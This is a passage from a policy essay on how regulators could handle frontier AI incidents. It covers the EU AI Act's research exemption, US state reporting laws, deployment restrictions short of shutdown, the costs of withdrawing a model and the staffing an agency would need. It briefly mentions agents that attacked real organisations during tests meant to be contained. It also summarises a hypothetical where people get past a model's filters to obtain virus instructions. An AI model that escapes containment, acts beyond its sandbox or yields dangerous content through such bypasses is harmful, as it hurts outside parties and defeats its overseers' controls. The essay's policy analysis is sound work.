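Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so the companies could argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

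The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That helps the Commission only partly, because the developers meant to keep their agents inside a test environment. If an agent attacked a real company during a test that was meant to be simulated, a court would have to decide whether to classify the test by the developer's intent or by what happened. The answer may also depend on whether the developer was already selling the model it tested.

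There is good reason to protect research, because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. Both companies also disclosed their incidents themselves, and the next company might keep quiet if every disclosure led to a large fine. But the organisations the agents attacked had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale.

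Vehicle law handled a similar question more simply. Cruise never offered its cars for sale, but it still had to report the crash, and it filed a recall. An AI law could exempt research that stays inside the developer's systems and apply once a model affects somebody outside. The remedy would usually be better containment, since there may be no product to withdraw.

### State laws in the United States

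California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

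Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model may have been involved.

Ordinary injuries can easily fall outside the state laws. SB 53's critical safety incidents include catastrophic harm, and injuries or deaths that result from stolen weights or from a developer losing control of its model. If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, any resulting injury fits none of these categories. NHTSA's General Order, by contrast, covers any crash that happens while driver assistance is on and puts someone in hospital.

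None of the three laws appears to give the state an express power to order a fix or withdraw a model. California's legislature came closer in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. A state can still sue under its general consumer protection law, but it would have to show that the developer broke that law, which could take years.

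An auditor who visits once a year can check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures and keeps proper records. But if a fault appears a week after the audit, the state needs somebody who can act before the next one.

### Restrictions short of a shutdown

Withdrawing a model is seldom the best response to a single fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out restrictions that a developer can apply to a hosted model, separately or in combination. The last column of the table below adds a weakness of each.

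| Restriction | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | Banned users can open new accounts |
| On how often people use the model | Cap requests per hour, or the number of apps built on it | Does nothing about a fault that is dangerous the first time |
| On what the model can do | Filter answers, shorten its memory, limit how far it acts on its own | Also affects people who use the feature safely |
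| On how people use it | Prohibit high-stakes uses, or cut off its access to tools | The developer may not know what a customer uses it for |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, power it off, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Everyone loses it, including people the fault never affected |

O'Brien and colleagues use two invented incidents to show how a developer might choose a response. In one, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, and people use the extra capacity to run harmful agents. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, which deals with the cause and takes little away from ordinary users.

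In the other incident, people use a leaked model to find ways past a stronger model's filters, and the stronger model starts producing instructions for a dangerous virus. The stronger model's developer considers keeping it available only to approved customers but concludes that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

They recommend triggering some restrictions automatically, because a model can do a lot of harm before managers can meet. People should still be able to act when the automatic system misses something. They also want developers to write their contracts so that they reserve the right to impose restrictions and customers can't object when their access changes suddenly.

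Developers have since adopted many of these measures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply for Mythos. OpenAI reported in "Managing frontier AI risk" that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of someone ordering a halt.

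A restriction also has to address the fault. In January 2026, people were using xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women. xAI first limited image generation on its social network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of offenders but left subscribers able to make the images. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI restricted the feature itself.

These measures remain largely the developer's choice. A regulator with a similar range of powers could first order the narrowest restriction likely to stop the harm, set a date to review it, and move to a broader one if the harm continued. It should normally leave the design of the patch to the developer, as NHTSA leaves the repair to the carmaker.

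### What people lose when a model disappears

An early case of sudden withdrawal came at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. They also found that more people used tools to bypass the block. The disruption was short, but few businesses had built ChatGPT into their products by then.

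Some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested, including some who had treated the model as a companion. The company restored it for paying customers within days. No safety order prompted the removal, but a regulator that withdrew a popular model would face the same reaction, including distress among some users.

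Companies may also become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it. Even a willing developer would find it much harder to turn off a model that sorts emergency calls or summarises hospital records.

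The painkiller example shows how easily a restriction can do more harm than the fault. The error sends about one child to hospital every 50 days. If the developer blocked every question about children's doses, 400,000 parents a day would get no answer. The block would be worse than the error if more than one in 20 million of those parents then guessed so badly that their child needed hospital treatment. Most parents would read the bottle instead, but one in 20 million is a very low threshold.

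The developer could avoid most of this harm by replacing the blocked answer with something useful, such as a dosing table checked by a pharmacist and the number of a poison helpline. This is a fallback, a substitute that takes over when the usual service stops. For a hospital or power company, the fallback might be an older model, a competitor's model or trained staff.

A fallback has to meet three conditions. It must not share the original model's fault, so an older version is no use if it contains the same error. It must handle the extra demand, and a rival provider may not have enough servers if half the market switches to it in an afternoon. The customer must also have tried it beforehand, since a hospital that has replaced its medical secretaries with a model, for example, can't rehire them within the hour.

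Regulators could require businesses with safety-critical uses to keep a fallback and test it regularly, and require developers to know who those businesses are. Where the danger allowed it, a withdrawal order could give those businesses a few days to switch while everyone else lost access immediately. If the model was helping people make weapons, even a few days might be too long. SB 1047 would have required developers planning for a shutdown to consider the disruption to critical infrastructure.

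### The staff and data a regulator would need

Legal powers are of limited use to an agency that can't find or understand faults, and NHTSA has had both problems. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, examined the NHTSA office that looks for defects after the office had missed a deadly ignition fault in General Motors cars for years. It found that one person did most of the first screening of drivers' complaints and set aside about 90% of them, and that some staff who interpreted statistical tests had no training in statistics.

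NHTSA later reorganised the office and improved its data systems, but a further audit in 2023 found that it was still missing its own targets for completing investigations on time. Such delays would matter more for AI because developers replace models quickly.

An AI regulator would have fewer companies to watch than NHTSA does, since only a handful train frontier models, but it would start with less information. NHTSA can inspect wreckage and gets complaints from drivers, who usually know which car they were in and what it did. A parent who asks a model about a child's medicine may not know that the dose it gave was wrong, and the best record of the conversation is on the developer's servers. The regulator would need the right to search samples of those records, with users' identities removed, and to test the current and earlier versions of the model with its own questions.

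The Cruise investigation gives an idea of the work involved. After making a written demand in *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five were collisions between a Cruise car and a pedestrian. The investigation covered 950 driving systems. The model in the painkiller example answers 146 million questions a year about children's doses, so the regulator would need software to find the suspicious answers and pharmacists to check them.

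A regulator would also need engineers who could tell whether a developer's explanation was plausible. Such engineers are expensive because AI companies compete for them. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on policy and promoting AI. Hiring outside experts, as the AI Act allows, would help with individual evaluations, but the regulator would still need enough permanent staff to decide what to ask and to notice when an answer left something out.

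The DMV learned of the dragging only by talking to another agency. An AI regulator should therefore have several independent sources, including hospitals, business customers, outside researchers and employees who can report problems without losing their jobs. It should also require a senior person at the developer to certify each important answer. US law already provides for this in vehicle defect investigations, but the specific fine for certifying a false answer is at most $1,364,624, about 1% of the maximum for withholding information. A developer with billions in revenue would need a much stronger deterrent.
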